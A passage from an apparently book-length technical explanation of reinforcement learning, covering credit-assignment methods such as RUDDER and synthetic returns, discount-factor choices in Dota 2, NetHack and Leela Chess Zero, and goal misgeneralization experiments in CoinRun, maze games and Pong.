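| Start | −3,750 | −3,750 |
| Passes gate 1 | −3,500 | +250 |
| Misses gate 2 | −3,750 | −250 |
| Passes gate 3 | −3,500 | +250 |
| Crosses the finish | −3,500 | 0 |

The new rewards add up to −3,500, the true score. The reward for passing a gate is now immediate and 500 points higher than for missing it, whatever happens at the other gates. With a perfect predictor, no action changes the expected later rewards, so the agent can judge each action by its average immediate reward.

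The total for each game stays the same even if the predictor is poor. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies therefore stay the same, provided there is no discounting. But a poor predictor can make learning slow. If it did not register the missed gate, its last prediction would be −3,250 and the remaining −250 would still arrive at the finish. Its prediction could also drop at something harmless, such as a passing tree, and then recover, producing a false penalty followed by a false reward.

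A subtler problem is that the predictor can infer the score from the number of missed gates once it appears on screen. Its prediction would then change when the number appeared, not when the skier missed a gate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*. To reduce it, they feed the network the differences between successive frames and train it to predict the score early.

In one test of RUDDER, only the first two moves on a small grid mattered, and the right moves lost 50 points at once but earned 150 at the end. When the final reward came after 20 moves, RUDDER needed about 1,050 games on average to learn the task. A form of Q-learning that passes errors back over many steps needed about 187,000, and potential-based shaping needed 170,000 to 190,000, depending on the potential.

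The gain on real games was smaller. Across 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO gave a higher final score in 29 and a lower one in 23. Most of the failures came from the predictor, which overfitted to the first levels of one game and produced false rewards in another. To save time, the predictor also processed only 512 steps at a time and used the critic's estimate for anything later. A near-perfect Skiing run would just fit within that limit, but a beginner's run of 1,300 steps would not.

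RUDDER also can't learn from games that all end with the same score. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which compares its own method with RUDDER, doesn't start training the predictor until the agent has produced at least two different returns. An agent that always stalls until time runs out would produce only one, so it has to explore before RUDDER can learn.

### Synthetic Returns: linking past states to a later reward

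Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, predict each reward as it arrives instead of the final score. The agent keeps a record of every state in the current game, and a network learns to explain the reward at step t as

b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)]

The term b is the part of the reward that the current state explains. The function c gives each past state's contribution, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that determines whether those contributions count at the current step. g should be close to 1 at the finish and close to 0 on most other steps. In the run with three ski gates, b at the finish could be the average penalty of −750, and c could be +250, −250 and +250 at the three ski gates. These sum to −500, the penalty for one missed gate.

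After training, c doesn't need the later state as an input. The program can therefore calculate c(sₜ) as soon as the agent reaches a state, and it adds this "synthetic return" to the reward:

new reward = α c(sₜ) + β × (game's reward)

Here α and β are fixed weights. On Skiing, Raposo and colleagues set β to 0, so the agent learned only from the synthetic returns. They used γ = 0.99, which gives almost no weight to a penalty 1,000 steps away. The agent still reached human performance, because c assigned the penalty near the gate. The same actor–critic agent without synthetic returns failed to learn.

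Raposo and colleagues also tested a key-and-door game, where the discount factor γ is harder to choose. The agent has 15 steps to find a key, then 60 steps in a room of apples worth 1 point each, and finally reaches a door worth 5 points if it has the key. The standard agent learned to collect the apples but not to fetch the key reliably, while the agent with synthetic returns learned to do both. A high γ adds noise in this game because the return credited to picking up the key includes the apple rewards as well as the door reward. Skiing has a longer delay but few unrelated rewards, which may be why C-DQN and MEME could solve it with ordinary credit assignment.

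On Skiing, the agent with synthetic returns reached human performance in less than 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for Agent57's best run. Raposo and colleagues describe this as 25 times more efficient, but that figure is a best case. They trained 40 agents with different random seeds and settings, stopped the less promising ones early and reported the best four. Results varied considerably between seeds even when the settings were similar. Running all 40 agents for 1.5 billion steps each would take 60 billion steps, more than Agent57's best run. Agent57 also used the same settings for all 57 games, while the settings for the synthetic-returns agent were tuned for Skiing.

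The method can also assign credit based on correlation rather than cause. Suppose that a skier who misses the first gate is always too far off line to reach the second. The two misses together lower the score by 1,000 points, and the network can fit the final penalty equally well by assigning all of it to either gate. If it assigns the penalty to the second, the agent gets no direct penalty for the mistake that caused both misses. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves this choice open.

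Such errors are more serious here than in RUDDER, because synthetic returns don't have to add up to the game's true score. They can count the same reward twice, and with β = 0 the true reward no longer corrects them. The agent could then learn to seek states that tend to precede good scores without causing them. A method meant to fix credit assignment would have created a misspecified reward.

### Separating skill from luck

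Other methods use hindsight. *Hindsight credit assignment*, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares how often the agent takes an action overall with how often it took that action in games with a particular result. Suppose a skier turns left before a gate in half of all runs, but in 80 per cent of the runs that pass it. If passing earns 1 point, the method credits a left turn in a successful run with 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 0.375 points. If the two proportions were equal, the turn would get no credit. *Counterfactual credit assignment*, which Thomas Mesnard and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses later events that the action didn't influence to estimate how much of the result was luck, and subtracts that part.

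Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that these methods can still confuse skill with luck. In their test, the agent's opening move leads to one of two branches. The agent's last move decides whether the reward is 1 or 0 on the skill branch, while a coin flip decides it on the luck branch. An agent that plays at random wins half the time on both, so the usual advantage gives the opening move no credit either way, even though the agent could learn to win every time only on the skill branch.

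Li and colleagues' method takes a game the agent has played and simulates it again with some actions replaced, keeping chance events the same wherever the game still follows its original course. It does this for different combinations of actions and averages how much each action changed the result. This average is a *Shapley value*, a standard way of dividing a joint payoff among the members of a team. Of the methods compared, including RUDDER and Synthetic Returns, only this one gave the opening move more credit on the skill branch. It also gave no credit to the last move on the luck branch.

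They tested the method only in three small environments whose states fit in a table. Skiing would be much harder, because a run has hundreds of actions and replacing any one of them can send the skier down a different part of the slope. The program would need to restart the game partway through many times, or learn a model of the game accurate enough to use instead.

Two other methods keep RUDDER's idea of moving rewards without changing their total. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) decides where each reward belongs using a graph of which events explain which outcomes, so it depends on that graph as RUDDER depends on its predictor. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's approach to language models, dividing the reward for a final answer among segments of the reasoning that led to it. Generating many continuations from each segment to estimate its value would be too slow for regular training,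 and using fewer, longer segments would make the credit less precise.

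## Dota 2, NetHack and chess: how the discount factor shapes play over long games

An agent playing Skiing needs a discount factor (γ) of at least about 0.998 to connect a missed gate with the finish. The discount factor is part of the goal, because it sets how much a later reward is worth. It is also a setting of the learning algorithm, and a high value makes learning slower and less reliable. This is why researchers sometimes train agents with a γ much below 1 even on Dota 2 and NetHack, which last far longer than a ski run.

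Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish two discount factors in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The *evaluation discount factor*, γ_eval, is part of the problem and is used to measure how good a policy is. The algorithm uses the *guidance discount factor*, γ, which designers can set lower than γ_eval. In most games γ_eval is effectively 1, because a win counts the same whenever it comes.

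### How close to 1 is close enough

An agent that could plan perfectly would play equally well with any γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold below 1, and that the same policy is optimal for every γ between that threshold and 1. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) describes such a policy as optimal for the average reward per step. In a game that ends, it also earns the highest undiscounted total.

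A finite problem has a finite number of fixed policies. Each policy's return from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the curves of two policies either coincide or cross a finite number of times. Among all the pairs of policies there must be a last crossing below 1, and the ranking of the policies stays the same as γ rises from there towards 1.

The corridor game with the 0.7 consolation prize has such a threshold. Fetching the key becomes the better choice at a γ of about 0.915 from the starting square and 0.837 from the square beside the key. From the square next to the door, it becomes better only at 0.942, because the agent can collect the prize in one move, while fetching the key and coming back takes seven. The threshold for the whole game is therefore 0.942, determined by that single square. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that it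 is easy to construct problems in which a handful of states push the threshold very high, and suggests that discount factors could vary from state to state.

The theorem doesn't give the threshold's value, which can be extremely close to 1 in long games. If the key's reward came 1,000 moves later than the consolation prize, γ would have to exceed 0.9996. With a delay of 20,000 moves, about the number of decisions in a game of Dota 2, it would have to exceed 0.99998. The threshold also depends on the size of the rewards. With a delay of only 100 moves, a consolation prize of 0.99 would raise it from 0.996 to 0.9999.

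### Why a high discount factor makes learning harder

A learning agent has to estimate returns from experience, and these become noisier as γ rises. Suppose that every reward includes independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance of the return is then

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²)

which is about half the effective horizon when γ is close to 1. The standard deviation of the return is 7 points at γ = 0.99, 22 at 0.999 and 41 at 0.9997. An action that raises the next reward by 1 point has the same advantage in all three cases. But the number of games it takes to detect that advantage grows with the variance, so an agent that learns from whole returns needs about 33 times as many games at γ = 0.9997 as at 0.99.

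This problem affects some algorithms more than others. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained agents to adjust the settings of an evolutionary search program while running. The runs varied greatly in length, and a conventional γ below 1 made the agents worse. A form of deep Q-learning learned well without discounting, while PPO had problems with variance. One likely reason is that Q-learning usually updates an estimate from a single reward and the estimate for the next state, so it doesn't add up the noise of a whole run.

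Q-learning has a different weakness, since errors in its estimates travel further when γ is high. Each update copies the estimate for the next state, including any error in it, and multiplies it by γ. If every update adds a new error of up to ε, the estimates can end up wrong by as much as

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

Per-step errors of up to ε can add up to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 3,333ε at γ = 0.9997. The total gets this large only if the errors all have the same sign. That can happen in Q-learning, because it always uses the action with the highest estimate and so tends to pick overestimates.

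### Limited data supports only a short plan

Jiang and colleagues studied what happens when an agent has only a small amount of data. Their agent tries every action in every state n times, builds a model of the game from what it saw, and then computes the best policy for that model. They proved a bound on how much worse this policy can be than the true best one. If h is the effective horizon the agent plans with, 1/(1−γ), and H is the true one, 1/(1−γ_eval), the bound is

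loss ≤ R_max × [(H − h) + 2ch²]

R_max is the largest possible reward, and no reward is negative. The term H − h is the cost of being short-sighted, which falls as the agent plans further ahead. The term 2ch² is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model, which rises with the square of the horizon. The factor c measures how unreliable the model is:

c = √( ln(2 × states × actions × policies / δ) / 2n )

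Here δ is the probability that the bound fails, and "policies" is the number of policies that could be optimal at the chosen γ.

If that number is fixed, the bound is lowest at h = 1/(4c). Since c is inversely proportional to the square root of n, doubling the best horizon takes four times as much data. For example, a problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies. If all of them are counted, γ_eval is 0.99 and the chance of failure is 5 per cent, the best horizon is about 10 steps with 10,000 samples of each action in each state, and about 96 steps with a million.

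These numbers are far too pessimistic to use in practice. Even at the best horizon, the bound allows a loss of 95 points out of 100 with 10,000 samples, and 52 with a million. But it is useful for understanding why a shorter horizon can help and how the best horizon changes with the amount of data.

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting. At γ = 0, assuming no ties, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be optimal. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on how the game responds to the agent's actions. In a problem with two actions, at least a quarter of all policies eventually could be. With many candidates and little data, some poor policy is likely to look good by chance.

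The experiment used 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions each. The agents had data from between 5 and 50 short stretches of play, and γ_eval was 0.99. The best guidance discount factor rose with the amount of data in almost every problem, but on average it never exceeded about 0.65. Choosing γ by cross-validation (building the model from part of the data and testing the policy on the rest) came close to the best fixed value for each amount of data.

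Search programs also do best when they look a moderate distance ahead. Jiang and colleagues gave a search program an accurate simulator of RockSample, a game in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, but limited it to 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated sequences of moves. A medium search depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner that used a learned model on four simulated control tasks, and varied how far ahead it looked. Looking between 6 and 14 steps ahead worked best. At 20 steps, the planner did between 8.8 and 85.8 per cent worse than at its standard setting on three of the tasks, and took more than three times as long.

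Most game-playing agents don't build an explicit model, but Amit and colleagues found a similar effect in temporal-difference learning. They proved that lowering γ has exactly the same effect as keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty to the learning objective, as long as one also rescales the rewards and the step size. The penalty for each state the agent visits is

(γ_eval − γ)/(2γ) × V(s)²

With γ_eval = 0.99, the weight on the V(s)² penalty is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5. The penalty pulls large value estimates towards zero, so a few lucky results don't skew the critic too much. It hardly affects states that the agent seldom visits, even though their estimates are usually the least reliable. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help less when the data covers the states unevenly, and their experiments on small random grids confirmed this.

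They also trained simulated robots with an actor–critic method on at most 200,000 steps of experience, and scored the final policies without discounting. With 200,000 steps, the best γ was around 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. With less experience, lower values generally worked better, down to 0.8 (a horizon of 5 steps) for a four-legged robot, although the results differed widely between tasks.

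### OpenAI Five: from one minute to fourteen

Data was less of a constraint for OpenAI Five, the team of agents that OpenAI trained to play Dota 2. The version that OpenAI described in June 2018 played 180 years of games against itself every day. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy the main building in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions per agent. While training this version, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of rewards from 46 seconds to about five minutes. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second.

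A later version of OpenAI Five defeated the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none in April 2019, and won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agent's effective horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds during training. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the corresponding final γ as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984.

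| γ | Where OpenAI used it | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | Start of the 2018 run | 1 min 7 s | 46 s | practically 0 |
| 0.9993 | Start of the horizon experiment | 3 min | 2 min 5 s | practically 0 |
| 0.9997 | End of the 2018 run | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 8 s | 0.002 |
| 0.99984 | End of the champion's training | 14 min | 9 min 42 s | 0.04 |

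Even with the highest γ, victory carried only 4 per cent of its full weight at the start of a 45-minute game. The agents therefore depended on rewards during the game, such as for collecting resources and killing enemies. OpenAI tested how much these rewards mattered in a simpler one-on-one version of Dota 2. An agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly. It reached the level of semi-professional players but did not match OpenAI's best agent.

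Berner and colleagues also tested the effect of the horizon by taking an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continuing its training with several different horizons. One copy kept the 180-second horizon, to separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of extra training. The longer the horizon, the more often the new agent beat the old one, up to the longest horizons they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes. The gains became smaller towards the end of this range.

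Berner and colleagues conclude that training could assign credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes. Their experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that a longer horizon helps an agent that is already skilled. They chose a trained agent because they didn't expect a beginner to plan far ahead.

Most of the long-range credit must have come through the critic, because with OpenAI Five's λ of 0.95, generalized advantage estimation reached only about 20 steps ahead, or less than three seconds of play. The network's memory was also trained on only 16 steps at a time.

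Another part of the project suggests that estimates can carry information over much longer periods. Berner and colleagues trained an extra output of the network to predict which team would win. The training data came in 30-second segments, so only the last segment of each game contained the result. In every other segment, the target was the network's own prediction at the end of the segment. The predictions still became reasonably accurate, so information about the result must have passed back through the whole game, one segment at a time.

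A very long horizon may not have been essential. After the match against Team OG, OpenAI trained a new agent called Rerun from scratch, and raised its horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds. Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five and needed about a fifth of the computing power. But Rerun trained on the final version of the game and the network throughout, while OpenAI had changed both more than twenty times during the original run. The comparison therefore leaves open whether a horizon of 840 seconds would have made Rerun stronger.

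At one stage, all five agents stayed together in a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fought anyone who came along. This looked like the result of a short horizon. Berner and colleagues describe it as a local optimum, with a higher reward in the short term but a lower one later, because the team lost the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI treated it as an exploration problem, so it assigned each hero to random lanes during training and penalised heroes that left them. A later test showed that this made little difference to early training, so it remains unclear what caused the habit or why it stopped.

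### NetHack: a discount factor that was too high

OpenAI had expected long games to require *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, in which a controller sets short-term goals for a lower-level policy. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hierarchy helps an agent look further ahead in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. A successful human game takes between 10,000 and 100,000 turns, and no AI system had won NetHack when the paper was published.

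They mainly rewarded the agent for revealing new parts of the dungeon map. They rejected the game's own score because an agent can keep raising it by staying on the first level and killing weak enemies as they appear, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept hitting targets. The map is finite, so an agent has to go deeper to keep getting this reward.

Matthews and colleagues first trained ordinary PPO agents with different discount factors for 8 billion steps each. The agents performed better with each increase in γ up to 0.9995, which gives an effective horizon of 2,000 steps. At higher values, performance collapsed. Matthews and colleagues think greater variance in the return is the likely cause, but they didn't test this directly, for example by checking whether larger batches of data would prevent the collapse.

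OpenAI Five did well with γ = 0.99984, which gives an effective horizon three times as long as the one at which the NetHack agents failed. It used the same basic algorithm, but with at least 30 times as many steps in each batch, which averages out more of the noise. It also reached its longest horizons gradually, after it had learned to play well. Either difference could explain why it succeeded and the NetHack agents didn't, but no experiment has compared the two games under the same conditions.

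The hierarchical agent had five rewards. The main one was for exploring the map, and the others were for going back up a level, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. Its controller chose a weight for each reward and kept these weights for 1 to 128 steps, while the lower-level policy acted to maximise the weighted sum. The controller learned only from the exploration reward. After 40 billion steps, this agent explored more than PPO, even when PPO received extra rewards of the same kind.

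Matthews and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical agent does better than PPO because its controller makes fewer decisions and can therefore plan further ahead, which would be the usual explanation. Varying the controller's discount factor while keeping the lower-level policy's at 0.999 made little difference. Even with the controller's discount factor close to 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, the hierarchical agent did better than PPO at 0.9995.

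Matthews and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to exploration, and the places the agents reached fit this explanation. Early in NetHack the dungeon splits, and a player who walks past the entrance to one branch, the Gnomish Mines, has to climb back up to find it. Ordinary PPO kept descending and entered the Mines in fewer than half of its games. PPO with an extra reward for going up entered them far more often, though its horizon hadn't changed. Only the hierarchical agent regularly explored both branches.

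The experiment shows that this controller's advantage didn't come from a longer horizon of its own. It doesn't show that NetHack can be played without looking ahead, because the lower-level policy had an effective horizon of 1,000 steps throughout, and PPO clearly benefited from a higher γ up to a point. The agents could also use a command that makes the character wait for 99 turns at once, which shortens some of the delays.

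### Leela Chess Zero: every winning move looks equal

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, avoids these problems by not discounting at all. A neural network estimates the likely result of each position, and a search uses the estimates to choose a move. The network learns from games that the program plays against itself, and its target for every position is the final result of the game, so a win in 10 moves has the same value as a win in 60.

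In a won endgame, almost every sensible move keeps the chance of winning close to 100 per cent, and the small differences between moves are mostly errors in the network's estimates. Leela could therefore move its pieces back and forth for a long time before finishing the game. The fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, eventually led it to make progress. Sutton and Barto's undiscounted maze robot similarly had no incentive to finish quickly.

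The shuffling counts as reward misspecification only if the designers wanted the program to win efficiently as well as win, because a slow win earned the same reward as a quick one. If they wanted only wins, the reward was correct and the shuffling was harmless.

The obvious repair is to discount, but this can make the program prefer a quick win to a safe one. Suppose that γ is 0.999 per move, and compare a line of play that wins in 10 moves with a probability of 95 per cent with one that wins in 60 moves with a probability of 99 per cent. If the game is otherwise drawn and a draw counts as 0, their values are

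0.95 × 0.999¹⁰ = 0.941 and 0.99 × 0.999⁶⁰ = 0.932

The program would choose the quicker line even though it is five times as likely to fail. With γ above about 0.9992, it would choose the safer line, consistent with Blackwell's theorem. But raising γ also weakens the incentive to win quickly. At γ = 0.9999, a certain win in 10 moves is worth only 0.0002 more than a certain win in 12, a difference that the network's errors could easily hide.

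Leela's developers found a different solution in 2020. They added an output to the network, the *moves-left head*, which predicts how many moves remain, and trained it on the actual lengths of past games. The search adds a small bonus to moves that should shorten the game when Leela is winning, or lengthen it when Leela is losing.

The bonus has an upper limit, so it can't outweigh a real difference in the chance of winning. Suppose the limit is equivalent to 1 percentage point. If two moves each have a 99 per cent chance of winning, the program chooses the quicker one. It won't choose a move with only a 95 per cent chance over them, however quick that move is. The training target for the result stays undiscounted, so the program's estimates of its winning chances don't change.

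### Learning with several discount factors at once

The moves-left head estimates speed and result separately, so one number doesn't have to express both. Several other methods also avoid relying on a single γ. Agent57 chose a discount factor before each game. *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) instead combines several discount factors at every move.

Their agent learns five sets of action values, with γ between 0.70 and 0.99, and measures how clearly the estimates favour one action over the others. If the estimates are similar, it gives more weight to the short-horizon values, which are quicker to learn. If one action stands out, it gives more weight to the long-horizon values. The agent still learns each set in the ordinary way, using that set's own γ.

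Albelaihi and Altahhan compared this agent with standard methods on eight small tasks, and gave each standard method the γ that suited it best. On Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, their agent took 6 per cent fewer steps over all of training than the next best method. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, it took 2 per cent fewer. On the other six tasks, at least one method with a fixed γ did better.

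They also tried a neural-network version on three tasks. It did 48 per cent better on Acrobot and 7.5 per cent better on Mountain Car than an agent whose γ rose steadily from 0.80 to 0.99. On Acrobot, the agent with the rising γ also did much worse than one with a fixed γ. Raising γ during training, as the designers of Navocado and OpenAI Five did, therefore does not always help, although this schedule, unlike Navocado's, did not depend on the agent's progress.

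These tasks are short, and none of the discount factors exceeded 0.99. The results show that an agent can avoid choosing a single γ with little downside, but they are weak evidence about games that last thousands of steps.

### Shortening the chain of updates

Another approach keeps the long horizon but passes values back several steps at a time. Each update adds the rewards from n steps to the estimated value of the state n steps later, which is weighted by γⁿ instead of γ. This reduces the largest possible accumulated error from ε/(1−γ) to ε/(1−γⁿ). At γ = 0.999, that maximum is 1,000ε with one-step updates but only about 20ε with 50-step updates. The disadvantage is that each update then depends on everything the agent did in those 50 steps, including its mistakes.

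Park, Frans and colleagues tested this idea in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). They trained agents on difficult simulated robot tasks using fixed datasets of recorded experience up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many standard methods stopped improving well below the best possible performance, regardless of the amount of data. Methods that shortened the chain, either by updating over several steps or by dividing the task between a high-level and a low-level policy, made much better use of the extra data.

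This result is compatible with the NetHack study, in which the hierarchy helped with exploration and not with long-term credit. Park and colleagues' agents learned from recorded data and didn't explore, so any improvement had to come from learning more from the same experience. In NetHack the agents gathered their own data, so a controller that tried more varied behaviour could help even if it made credit assignment no easier. A hierarchy can help in both ways, and designers can separate the two effects by training on a fixed set of recorded games.

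### Features learned at short horizons

A neural network that estimates long-term values has to learn *features*, the internal patterns that describe what matters on the screen, and use them to predict returns. With a high γ, the targets for these predictions keep shifting because they depend on other estimates that are still changing. In *Short-to-Long*, Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) therefore let networks with shorter horizons learn some of the features.

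The agent contains four networks that learn from the same experience, with effective horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its features to the one with the next longer horizon. Learning updates don't pass back the other way, so the shifting long-term targets can't disturb the short-term networks. Only the last network, with γ = 0.99, chooses actions, and the agent's goal stays the same.

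A change in an estimate k steps ahead affects a target in proportion to γᵏ, multiplied by a factor that depends on λ. At 32 steps, the effect is 21 times smaller at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.99. But with the λ of 0.65 that Che and colleagues used on Atari, estimates that far ahead hardly matter at either setting. If all the estimates ahead changed by 1 point in the same direction, the target would change by about 0.97 points at γ = 0.99 and 0.76 points at γ = 0.9. This modest difference builds up over repeated updates.

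Che and colleagues measured how much the targets changed during training on 16 Atari games. The targets of the short-term networks were steadier in all 64 comparisons with an agent whose four networks all used γ = 0.99. The method scored higher than a single-network version of the same agent on 40 of the full set of 57 games. The median improvement was small, about 5 per cent of the gap between random play and a human player.

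Part of the benefit came from having four connected networks, regardless of their horizons. The full method averaged 1.06 and the single network 0.93, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. When all four networks used γ = 0.99, the average was about 1.00, so the shorter horizons account for a little under half of the improvement. A single network with as many parameters as the four combined scored only about 0.94, so size alone explains very little of the improvement.

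On simulated walking and running tasks, the agent with four networks was slightly behind on average during the first half of training and ahead during the second. Che and colleagues suggest that the short-term features have to develop before they can help the network that chooses actions. Designers who run only a short test could therefore reject a method that would have helped later.

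## CoinRun and Pong: agents that learned the wrong cue

Agents trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game, already do well on their training levels, which is where a better discount factor or more exploration can raise scores. They run into trouble only when someone moves the coin. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so their layouts vary greatly, but in the standard game the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

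Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, using PPO for 200 million steps. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This was the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization.

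Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels, some with the coin at the end and some with it in a random place. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end roughly a third as often as before. Larger shares reduced the failures further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. To allow for this, the researchers worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

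### Why the reward is not at fault

Suppose a second designer gives the agent 10 points for reaching the end of the level and nothing for the coin. On a training level that the agent finishes in T moves, its return from the start is 10γᵀ⁻¹ under either reward. The reward at each step is also the same, and so is every temporal-difference error, advantage and update. Given the same random numbers, the two designers would end up with the same agent. The agent cannot learn from these levels which of the two rewards it is receiving.

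The two policies earn different rewards only when the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level. An agent that goes for the coin then earns 10 points, while one that heads for the end earns them only if it happens to touch the coin on the way. The intended policy scores more, so the reward isn't misspecified. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which got a high score for doing the wrong thing, the CoinRun agent gets a low score for it.

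The discount factor doesn't explain the failure either. Langosco and colleagues used γ = 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, the maximum length of a CoinRun level. The agent also reached the coin many times in training, so it had plenty of successes to learn from.

Training can't distinguish between the two policies, and Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn the easier one. Running to the right doesn't require the agent to recognise a small object on the screen.

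Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels made a surprisingly large difference. If an agent that always runs to the end picks up a randomly placed coin 55 per cent of the time, it loses an average of only 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points per level on this mixture, less than 1 per cent of the maximum. But 2 per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, and on those the agent can earn more only by responding to the coin.

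### DeepMind's replication

Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network that has a memory. They report in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. Its reward on the altered levels therefore came mostly from running into the coin by accident.

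They then varied where the coin could lie during training, instead of how often it moved. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level. That small variation was enough to make the coin a better cue than the wall. The averages come from ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 levels.

### Cheese, gems and too many keys

A little variation in training isn't always enough to stop an agent from learning the wrong cue. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner instead. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide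 until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere, so it could not rely on the target's position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. This would be goal misgeneralization if the designers had wanted it to collect lines, but the training levels did not distinguish that goal from collecting yellow objects.

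Agents don't always favour colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour, and the cross was the most influential feature. Their objects and mazes differed from those of Langosco and colleagues, so the preference seems to depend on the specific shapes and colours as well as on the network.

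In the third game, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so each key let the agent open one more chest, and collecting keys as fast as possible worked well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, which reduced its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

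Marklund and colleagues studied a similar confusion of means and ends, but in their case the designer mistakenly rewarded the means. Here the designers rewarded only the end, and the agent came to favour the means because they had been scarce throughout training.

### The policy and the critic learned different things

PPO trains a policy and a critic together. After training, only the policy chooses moves, so it can take actions that the critic rates poorly. Langosco and colleagues examined both the policy and the critic in CoinRun.

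The critic estimated the value of 950 images from different parts of a level, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference.

To test the policy, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic typically gave its highest value estimate just before the wall, so if the policy followed the critic's estimates, the agent would stop at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. On the training levels, reaching the wall and moving right both lead to the coin.

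A critic can therefore be unreliable for predicting what the policy will do. Studying a network only on its training levels can mislead in the same way. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues analysed a CoinRun agent and found that its value estimate appeared to respond to the coin. When Langosco and colleagues ran that agent on levels where the coin had been moved, it ran past the coin, as their own agent had.

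### Pong: watching the opponent instead of the ball

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent can beat the built-in opponent without watching the ball.

Researchers built game-playing agents whose decisions a person can follow. Each agent lists the objects on the screen, works out relations such as the distance between two of them, and uses a decision tree to pick an action. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

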